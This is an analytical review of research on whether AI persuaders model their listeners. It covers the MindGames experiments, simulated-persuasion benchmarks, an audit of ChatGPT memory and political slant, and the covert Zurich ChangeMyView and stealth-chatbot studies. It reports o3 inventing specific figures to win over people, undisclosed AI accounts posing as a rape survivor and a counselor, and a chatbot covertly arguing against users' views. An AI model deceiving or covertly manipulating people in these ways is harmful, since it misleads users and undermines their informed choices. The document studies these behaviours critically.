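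The tie with the debaters is harder to explain by counting claims. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Perhaps they chose claims that suited the listener better, or people gave more weight to an argument from someone who seemed human. The persuaders' own accounts don't suggest that attentive listening was the reason. Conversations in which they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those in which they reported relying mainly on facts.

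Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. More claims also make it more likely that a person will hear the argument that works on them. If that is the reason, making many claims would substitute for audience modeling.

Suppose there are 40 possible arguments for a policy, and only three would move a particular listener. A persuader who picks 37 at random will almost certainly include at least one of the three. With 12 arguments the chance is about 67 percent, and with five it is about 34 percent. Knowing which arguments suit this listener would barely help the fast AI, which makes 37 arguments, but it could nearly triple the chance that the debater, who makes five, uses one that works.

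This might be one reason personal data added only 0.43 points to the chatbots' persuasive effect in the British experiments. The same data could help a model more if it had to keep its messages short, as in a text-messaging campaign. Researchers could test this by giving the slower AI a profile in some conversations and hiding people's stated reasons from it in others. If the explanation is right, limiting how much a model can write would make it less persuasive overall but more dependent on knowing its audience.

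## Games that test whether models infer what a listener knows and wants

A persuader who can make 37 arguments hardly needs to know which ones suit the listener. To test whether models can work this out when they have to, researchers have built games in which players can lose by saying too much.

These games test theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants. Older tests ask the model about a situation it takes no part in. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, somebody moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. A model can answer correctly by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing Sally's beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a game called MindGames to test whether a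 model can find out what somebody knows and wants, and use that to change their decision. The paper calls this ability planning theory of mind.

### Why telling the target everything fails

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader sees all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target sees only five and initially prefers C.

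In the paper's worked example, the target wants faster development, safer models and more trust. It doesn't yet know that A speeds up development, that B speeds up development and raises trust, or that C makes the models less safe. Suppose the target scores each proposal by adding a point for each change it likes and subtracting one for each it dislikes, and that the five facts it already knows give C a score of 1 and the others 0.

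| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, its earlier choice |
| That, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about B. A target with different values or knowledge would need different facts. In some games the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in others it has to ask or infer.

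Guessing at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts help the persuader and two spoil the result. A persuader who draws a fact at random six times avoids both spoilers in about 22 percent of games, and draws both helpful facts in about 34 percent of those. The overall success rate is 7.5 percent, the highest for any number of random draws.

### Results with a bot and with people

Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, with human persuaders in three experiments, each with a different kind of target. In the first, the target was a bot that accepted every stated fact, answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and never changed its values, so rhetoric couldn't persuade it. In the second, people played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal under those values. In the third, people used their own values, which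 the researchers had estimated from a survey.

| Target | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown | People, information hidden | People, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot (about 200 games per cell) | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% (43 games) | 66% (35) | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| Person with their own values | 43% (23) | 94% (18) | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

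Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when the information was hidden. In one transcript, o3 began by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and also revealed facts about B and C. It didn't check whether the bot wanted faster development or more public trust until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. In these games, o3 made an average of 5.3 disclosures and asked about the bot's knowledge or values 4.7 times. Human persuaders averaged 2.5 disclosures and 6.1 such questions.

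When people played assigned roles and the information was hidden, o3 asked such questions only 0.4 times per game, but it still won half of the games. Moore and colleagues infer that persuasion can succeed without planning based on the listener's mental states. They think people can build a causal model of another mind when a task requires it, while o3 may rely on learned associations between situations and arguments that tend to work.

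The researchers also checked what the bot would have chosen after reading the messages sent to people. In the hidden games with assigned values, the bot would have sided with the persuader only 2 percent of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The messages that won people over therefore rarely contained the right combination of facts.

o3 invented some of what it told people. In one successful conversation about school lunches, it said that the extra options in a rival proposal would cause 15 to 20 percent food waste. In another, about ocean energy, it promised that 2 percent of revenue would go to restoring kelp beds and coral. The game gave only the direction of each effect, so o3 must have made up these details, which could have impressed almost any listener.

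Finding out what someone knows before deciding what to tell them is more like a tutor diagnosing a student's errors than like whatever persuaded these people. If this inference is right, weakening that skill in a model might harm its teaching more than its persuasion.

### How well the inference holds up

A model that fails against the bot may still be able to use information about a listener. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, on the first version of the game. It won only 10 to 20 percent of games where this information was hidden. Its success rate rose to 80 percent when the format made it choose between asking and telling at each turn, and to 60 percent when it saw one example of a successful game. A hint that it might ask questions didn't help. Each figure comes from only 20 games,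 but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once something got it to ask early enough. o3's 65 percent success rate with the information shown also suggests that its main problem was getting that information.

Human targets may have solved that problem for o3 by volunteering information. For example, a person who asks which proposal would do the most for the environment reveals that they care about it. o3 might therefore have been modeling its listeners even in the hidden games. Moore and colleagues accept that volunteered information probably helped, but they point out that if o3 had used it to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

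That reply is weaker than it looks, because the bot kept its first preference when two proposals tied for the top score, while people were free to switch. In a fifth of the games with assigned values, the person and the bot made different choices that were equally good on the facts revealed. In another fifth, the person's choice was better than the bot's given all nine facts. Agreeing with the persuader was often sensible, and doesn't by itself show that rhetoric worked.

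The samples with human targets are also small. The researchers kept 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with people's own values. They usually dropped a game because the target's first choice, made before any messages, didn't fit the values the researchers had assigned or estimated. In the last experiment, this removed about three quarters of o3's games. Its 94 percent is 17 wins out of 18, and its 43 percent is 10 out of 23. A rough calculation gives an uncertainty range of 74 to 99 percent for the first and 26 to 63 percent for the second. With the information hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not significant in either experiment with human targets.

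Showing o3 the target's knowledge and values still made a large difference in two of the three experiments. Against the bot, it raised success more than tenfold, based on about 400 games. When people used their own values, success more than doubled, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers restored the excluded games with mismatched first choices. When people were assigned values, the gain was smaller and not significant.

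These gains look very different from the 0.43 points that personal data added in the British experiments. One likely reason is that in MindGames the best message depends on the listener, and the persuader sees exactly what the listener knows and values about the decision.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 also benefited from giving people so much information, which would fit the link between information density and persuasion in the large survey experiments. Their own analysis gives this little support. After accounting for who was persuading, they found no clear relationship between the number of different facts revealed and success, and longer messages were associated with less success in the games with assigned values.

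### Newer models in a related game

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on planning actions, instead of arguments, to make characters believe certain things. The models had to do this by directing people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could bring him in to see it, send him out, and then move the machine. Some tasks required one character to have a belief about another character's belief.

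GPT-5 succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks that involved a false belief, compared with 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, all of whom had passed two easy screening tasks. It also completed 74 tasks despite getting at least one of the matching written questions wrong, so tests that consist only of written questions may underestimate what a model can do.

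This game resembles the version of MindGames that shows the information. The characters always obey, and their beliefs come from events that the model controls, so the model doesn't need to ask them anything. GPT-5 often asked about people's circumstances in the persuasion experiments by Chen and colleagues, and it might do the same in MindGames. We don't yet know whether GPT-5 or any later model would ask before revealing too much.

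### Persuading simulated people

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten models can persuade simulated clients to change their opinions, outlook or behavior. DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client from a profile that covered personality, speaking style and similar traits, and it also scored the conversations on a nine-point scale. The persuaders normally couldn't see the profile. Showing it to them raised their scores for persuasive effect by an average of 18 percent.

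Han and colleagues also gave two of the models a profile of someone other than the listener. In debates, DeepSeek-v3.2 as persuader scored 4.81 without a profile, 5.17 with the wrong one and 5.87 with the right one, so about a third of the gain came from having any profile at all. In everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport, the wrong profile lowered its score from 3.34 to 3.08, and the right one raised it to 4.53.

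But each simulated client was instructed to act out its profile, so a persuader with the profile had the same text that shaped the client's replies. No campaign has anything like that for a real voter. The persuader and the client may also share stereotypes about, say, a results-oriented engineer, so a message could fit the simulated engineer better than a real one.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave each simulated person a hidden type of resistance, such as tying their position to their identity or objecting to any pressure. The best of five existing models won full agreement in 25.8 percent of 120 scenarios. The researchers trained a much smaller model against the simulator. After every turn, they privately asked the simulated person questions such as whether the persuader understood their worries, and rewarded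 the model for moving the answers toward yes. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5 percent of scenarios. It may have learned to diagnose resistance in general, or only how this simulator behaves.

Simulated people can respond to persuasion very differently from real ones. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulators with a persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the target moved an average of 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated person by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one.

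Moore and colleagues then ranked this repeater alongside five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The repeater came second against the ordinary simulator, first against a version with extra information about related beliefs, and last against a third simulator, which updated an explicit set of probabilities after each argument. A language model acting as judge rated the third simulator's conversations about as human as real ones, but that simulator was barely better than the others at reproducing real people's belief changes. A high score against any one simulator could therefore reflect the simulator as much as the persuader.

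Common ways of checking simulations can miss this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies that rely on experts finding the results plausible, or on people failing to tell simulated answers from human ones. A simulated voter could pass both checks and still be persuaded by arguments that would not persuade a real voter. Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients with real people, but with only five people, in 50 conversations. The persuader's scores with a person and with that person's simulated version correlated at about 0.5.

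Researchers can use a simulated target to test whether a persuader can discover a hidden trait and use it. The results don't measure how much that ability matters with real people, because the target's designer decided how strongly the trait would affect its replies.

### Predicting what will persuade a real person

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides evidence from unscripted discussions. Users post an opinion with their reasons and give a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, trained a system to search a user's earlier posts and comments and write a profile relevant to the new post. A second model used the profile to predict which comments had earned a delta.

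With Llama-3.3-70B making the predictions, the profile raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of real successes the model found, and it can rise simply because a model predicts success more often. The chance that the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one is a better measure of whether the profile helped to tell them apart. Guessing would give 0.5. With the profile, this chance rose only from 0.65 to 0.68 for Llama and fell from 0.64 to 0.63 for GPT-4o mini. The user's post and the comment already contained nearly all the information these models could use.

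Demographic profiles did worse than the trained profiles with all three models tested. With GPT-4o mini, they lowered F1 to 0.08, from 0.25 with no profile.

Rankings of a user's old posts by usefulness also barely correlated across the three models, with correlations between about 0 and 0.08. If an old post revealed something lasting about what persuades its author, the rankings should agree at least a little. The usefulness scores may have been too noisy to show such agreement, and stronger models might get more from the same history.

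## Field experiments and audits of assistants that remember the user

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which facts about a person the model received, and the conversation usually ended within half an hour. Consumer assistants collect such facts over months or years, from questions about recipes, job applications and sick relatives. Studying these products in use shows how they respond to users with real histories, but researchers lose much of the control they need to identify which fact about a person changed an answer.

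### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats. The version released in June 2026 also updates memories as time passes, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

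OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a question about what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recalls the user's camera, waterproof housing and flashes, and recommends a particular trigger. The same stored facts that make the second answer a better explanation for this user would also make it a better sales pitch.

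Besides past chats, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions as sources. Custom instructions are a profile that users write themselves, in fields of up to 1,500 characters. They apply to every chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and ChatGPT lists the chats or files that contributed to some replies. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the lists are complete. Users can also tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, but this doesn't delete the original chat or file. Users therefore can't find out from the product exactly why ChatGPT gave a particular answer. To learn how memory affects answers, an outsider has to compare answers with and without it.

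Even with memory off, an assistant may have information about the user. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" mode that ignores memory and custom instructions, but the company may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data with memory off. OpenAI's help page mentions the account name only in connection with the chat history setting. Both could be right, since the help page describes when ChatGPT may use the name, while the audit describes what the model can see.

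### An audit before the midterms

CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users between October 31 and November 3, 2026, in the last days before the US midterm elections. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account. Some were requests for information, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

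The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side), without being told whether ChatGPT had used memory.

Asking twice per setting shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the setting stays the same. Suppose its answer to a voter about tariffs scores +1 with memory and 0 without it. With only one answer per setting, nobody could tell whether memory caused the gap or the answers would have varied that much anyway. If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.6 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.7, memory adds about 0.1 points to the difference.

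The real addition was about that size. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party, equivalent to about one answer in twelve shifting by a full point. Random variation affects this figure less because it moves some answers toward the participant's party and others away, and these shifts mostly cancel out over many answers.

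The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory made no substantial difference to tone or to the sources ChatGPT used, so CITP attributes the slant to what the answers emphasized.

The audit found answers slanted toward what people already believe, not persuasion away from it. These answers might harden existing opinions, but the audit didn't measure anyone's opinions.

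It also can't show why the answers leaned. ChatGPT may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, or it may have been picking facts relevant to their lives. A soybean farmer who asks about tariffs might get an answer about lost exports, and a steelworker might get one about protected jobs. A judge could reasonably rate the first answer as favoring Democrats and the second as favoring Republicans. The slant would then be a side effect of choosing relevant facts, as any good explainer does.

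Switching the whole memory on or off can't separate these possibilities, or show whether a person's job, earlier political questions or something else made the difference. A laboratory experiment could vary one fact at a time, but its invented user wouldn't have years of real chats.

CITP warns that its analyses are preliminary and the numbers may change. The evidence for a lean toward the user's own party (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence for an overall difference between settings (p < 0.001). If the lean is real, it could affect many people. In surveys that CITP cites, 8 to 40 percent of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the question.

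### Five days of advice

When an assistant has remembered a user for a long time, the user has also known it for a long time, and either the memory or the familiarity could change how people treat it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to separate the two in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

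In one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In another, it received a growing summary of earlier sessions, as an assistant with memory would. In the last group, it received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a questionnaire about the participant's life, habits and personality. The questionnaire typically took 26 minutes, so the profile was much more detailed than the handful of demographic facts used in most persuasion experiments.

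Participants noticed the personalization, but most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, whether or not it remembered them. Neither kind of personalization made people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

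Some outcomes did differ from the group without personalization. The table gives these differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up the chatbot's advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Accepting plausible suggestions in the overreliance test | +0.17 | +0.10, not significant |
| Personal details disclosed per conversation | +0.25, borderline | No significant difference |
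| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No significant difference | +0.29 |
| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Finding it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16 | −0.03, not significant |

The lower uptake of advice in the first session is odd, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it. That could explain the reaction to the chatbot with the survey profile, but not to the one with an empty memory. Both chatbots had also received instructions on how to personalize, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference. The heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues had the same problem.

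The gap narrowed over the week, but the change was significant only for the survey group. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a little under half of the gap remained on the fifth day for the survey group, and about three quarters remained for the memory group.

The measure most relevant to audience modeling is the number of personal details users revealed. It rose by about 0.16 per session without personalization and by about 0.25 with memory, although both groups reported equally intimate conversations. Memory may therefore lead users to reveal more, which gives the assistant more to remember. But the difference in the five-day average, 3.34 details against 3.04, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

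The groups differed on human experts because, after five days of chatbot advice, people with the memory chatbot or the plain one had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those with the survey profile had not. This is the only difference in the table that was significant after the correction the researchers applied to their preregistered outcomes. They treated most of the others as exploratory, and with so many outcomes a few would probably reach significance by chance.

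An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which the DeepMind team cites, had broadly similar results. Access to chat history did not make a chatbot more likable or engaging, but it made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

### The secret experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum in an attempt to change people's minds. Neither the audit nor the DeepMind trial involved using a chatbot to persuade anyone.

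The researchers tested three kinds of comment. Generic comments came from a model that read only the post it was answering. For personalized comments, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas for changing someone's mind. Inferring profiles from what people had written for other purposes is closer to what a real covert campaign could do than asking participants to fill in a survey.

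A draft summary reported that about 18 percent of personalized comments and 17 percent of generic ones earned a delta, compared with about 9 percent for the fine-tuned model and 3 percent for human commenters. Personalization therefore appeared to add about one percentage point. Even with 600 comments of each kind, the margin of error on that difference would be more than four points, so the result is compatible with no benefit or a modest one. The generic comments also answered the reasons that posters had given, so the comparison again tested what a profile adds to reading the person's own words.

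The comparison with human commenters is much harder to interpret because the AI accounts could invent personal experience to suit the argument, which an honest commenter can't do. Some claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Both the generic and the personalized comments could include such inventions, so the comparison between those two is less affected.

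The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They objected that users had never agreed to take part, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had profiled people without their knowledge. They also said that the university's ethics commission had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the researchers then switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

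The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that telling users would have spoiled the test. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. Outsiders can't check the draft's figures without a published paper and data, so the figures deserve little weight even where they agree with better evidence.

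### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A persuader inside an assistant that people already use could wait for a good moment instead of interrupting strangers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, some participants got a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others got an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and another group got the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

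Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect is close to the largest that Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiments, so Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

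Two explanations would fit the small average. If the policy came up with only one participant in ten, and the chatbot moved those people as much as an open conversation would have, the average shift would be about 0.036. If the policy came up with nearly everyone, the quiet arguments must have been very weak. A survey experiment avoids this ambiguity by making everyone discuss the topic, but it can't show how often people would choose to discuss it. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade.

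The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of personalization. The stealth chatbot had to know each person's view to argue against it, but Kalla didn't compare it with an equally persistent chatbot that knew less about its users. Without that comparison, the result can't show that knowing the user is useless to a persuader, but it does suggest that even a persuader with weeks of access to someone may have few chances to use what it knows.

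Campaigns face a similar obstacle. Simon argues that getting people's attention is the hard part, and cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

Tadepalli points to the 2026 midterms, in which Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect elections and polls can be wrong. His figures on attention are more informative. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7 percent replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if every voter who replied had shifted as much as the people in Kalla's open conversations,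 support among all the voters texted would have risen by less than 0.4 percentage points.

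## How tutoring systems estimate what a student knows

In Kalla's experiment, the stealth chatbot may have had few chances to use its information about people. A tutoring program, by contrast, gets new evidence about its student with every answer. For decades, such programs have used those answers to build a learner model, a running estimate of what the student knows, misunderstands and is ready to learn. A persuader could use some of the same estimates, and the amount of overlap affects how much teaching would suffer if developers removed the shared ones.

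### Bayesian knowledge tracing

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that taught college students to write short pieces of code in Lisp. Corbett and Anderson divided this skill into small rules, such as how to extract the first item from a list. For each rule, the program kept a probability that the student had learned it. Researchers now call the method Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats every rule as either learned or unlearned and assumes students never forget.

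The method uses four probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a student already knows a rule before using it for the first time (the prior). A student who knows the rule still makes a mistake with probability 0.1 (a slip). One who doesn't know it gets the right answer anyway with probability 0.2 (a guess). If the student answers correctly, the chance that she knew the rule is

P(known | correct) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

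She may also have learned the rule by practicing it. If the learning probability is 0.15, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.08, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.22.

The program can also use these numbers to predict that she will get the next answer right with probability 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.75. If she does, the estimate passes 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson's program counted a rule as mastered. The program kept setting extra exercises until every rule in a section reached that level. The 25 students in their study needed an average of 23 extra exercises beyond the 40 required ones.

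The predictions were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual accuracy across 203 steps in the required exercises. But among students the program counted as having mastered the same rules, those who had needed more exercises did worse on a later quiz. Corbett and Anderson suggest several reasons, including that some students had learned rules that worked in the exercises without understanding how lists are structured. The program couldn't directly track that understanding, only whether students manipulated symbols correctly.

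### What right and wrong answers leave out

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a test of AI systems on teaching tasks, includes a learner who answers eight subtraction problems. In every column, the learner takes the smaller digit from the larger one, so 52 − 38 would come out as 26 instead of 14. This rule reproduces all eight answers, including two correct ones that didn't require borrowing from the next column. A program that tracked borrowing as a separate skill would correctly estimate that the learner hasn't learned it, but wouldn't identify the rule the learner is following instead, which a teacher needs to correct.

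A learner model can include such rules if its designer adds a third status. *AdaTutor* (2026) marks each piece of knowledge in a simulated student's record as mastered, unmastered or replaced by a particular false belief, such as "twice means two more."

A tracer that counts only right and wrong first attempts can also miss partial knowledge. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python tutor that was later tested in a trial in Taipei high schools. Students rarely got a program right on the first attempt, often because of a syntax error, so such a tracer would never have registered mastery of anything. The researchers instead estimated each student's starting performance, highest achievable performance and learning speed.

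Much of the evidence for these estimates came from a language model that read students' code edits and chats. It could tell edits that added a missing check from edits that only changed the spacing, and students who asked how two commands differed from students who kept asking for the answer. Such requests are some evidence of a student's motivation, which a list of right and wrong answers barely records.

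### Estimates from what students write

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained a small Llama model to read a tutoring conversation and estimate the student's ability, θ, and the difficulty of the tutor's next question, *d*. They then calculated the chance of a correct reply as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − d)))

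The chance of a correct reply is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and α sets how quickly that chance changes as the difference between them grows. In conversations with real students, the system correctly predicted whether a reply would be right 64 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 62 percent for older methods that used only records of right and wrong answers. The chance that it ranked a correct reply above an incorrect one was 0.65, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the older methods. For students simulated by GPT-3.5, that chance was 0.77, possibly because simulated students are more predictable than real ones.

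Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, seem to find the opposite. Their specialized knowledge-tracing models correctly predicted 72 to 73 percent of students' answers to math questions. Without special training, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5 predicted 59 to 67 percent, no better than a baseline that ignored the student. But the language models were given only the questions and whether the student had answered them correctly, with no conversation. Language models may therefore be most useful when students' own words contain evidence that marks don't. All three were also small and old by late 2026, so larger ones might do better even with marks alone.

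Naming a student's misconception is harder than predicting a wrong answer. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to choose from 55 algebra misconceptions, and the best model was right 54.5 percent of the time. Mistral-7B was the best of the five at noticing mistakes when the data included both right and wrong answers, but it never named more than 26 percent of the misconceptions correctly.

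Some of these errors may be disagreements about wording. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) includes a real conversation in which a student chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor's diagnosis was that he confused squaring with doubling, while the model's was that he multiplied the base by the exponent. Both mistakes give 14, and the two diagnoses may describe the same habit.

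Larger and newer models still have trouble diagnosing students' mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 transcripts of 100 moments when real students made a mistake. The models had to classify each mistake, for example as a careless slip, a wrong choice of operation or a conceptual gap, or decline to diagnose it. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed more with each other (0.76 to 0.78) than with the experts' final labels (0.52 to 0.60).

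The models often made the same mistake of diagnosing a conceptual gap where the experts didn't. They did this in 35 percent of judgments about transcripts that the experts considered too unclear to diagnose. In one transcript, the student's answer broke off halfway through a division, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutor that acted on such a diagnosis might reteach something the student already understood.

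Despite these figures, the models may not have been much worse than people. The two experts' independent labels had a kappa of only 0.59, and they had to settle 29 disagreements by discussion. The task is hard partly because a short transcript often doesn't contain enough evidence.

### How much human tutors know, and how much they need to

Human tutors can see a student's face and handwriting, but they miss a lot. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997), undergraduates taught eighth graders how blood circulates. Twice in each session, the student drew the path of the blood while the tutor drew what they thought the student understood. Fifteen pairs provided usable data.

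The tutors identified 63 percent of the facts that students were missing, but only 7 percent of the wrong ideas that students expressed. They recognized a student's overall picture of circulation 82 percent of the time when it was correct, but only 15 percent of the time when it was not. Tutors mostly assumed that students had understood what they were told. This bias is the opposite of the one in Cohn and colleagues' study, where the models identified too many conceptual gaps.

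In a fuller analysis published in 2004, the same three researchers concluded that tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had, but were very poor at diagnosing the student's own alternative account. Professional experience helps somewhat. When 21 teachers and 25 university students tutored people on the same topic, the teachers estimated more accurately how many concepts a person would know.

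If tutors know so little about their students' errors, detailed diagnosis may not be the main reason tutoring works. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues compared explanations of tutoring's benefits based on the tutor's skill, the student's own activity and the interaction between the two. They suggested that students may benefit largely from having many chances to answer, ask and explain. Letting students talk may also help the tutor. In the 1997 study, tutors who could only prompt students to explain noticed 70 percent of the missing facts, compared with 54 percent for tutors who taught however they liked. That difference is only suggestive, because one group had ten pairs and the other had five.

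Computer tutors offer some support for this view. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) cites VanLehn's meta-analysis, which found that programs giving help at each step of a problem were nearly as effective as human tutors. Such programs can adapt to an estimate of which skills a student has mastered without modeling everything else about the student.

Lee and colleagues tested the value of diagnosis more directly by giving tutoring models a correct diagnosis, a deliberately wrong one or none. Afterward, 76.6 percent of the simulated students solved a new problem when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 80.8 percent when it had the wrong one and 78.5 percent when it had none, but none of these differences was significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or GPT-5-mini, which played the students, may have given up its misconceptions after any sensible lesson. Real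 students might not give up theirs so easily.

Many AI tutors have no explicit learner model. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that only 20 built an explicit estimate of the learner, and 14 used that estimate to choose what the tutor did next. But the other tutors could still read the student's messages, as could the persuasive chatbots without profiles.

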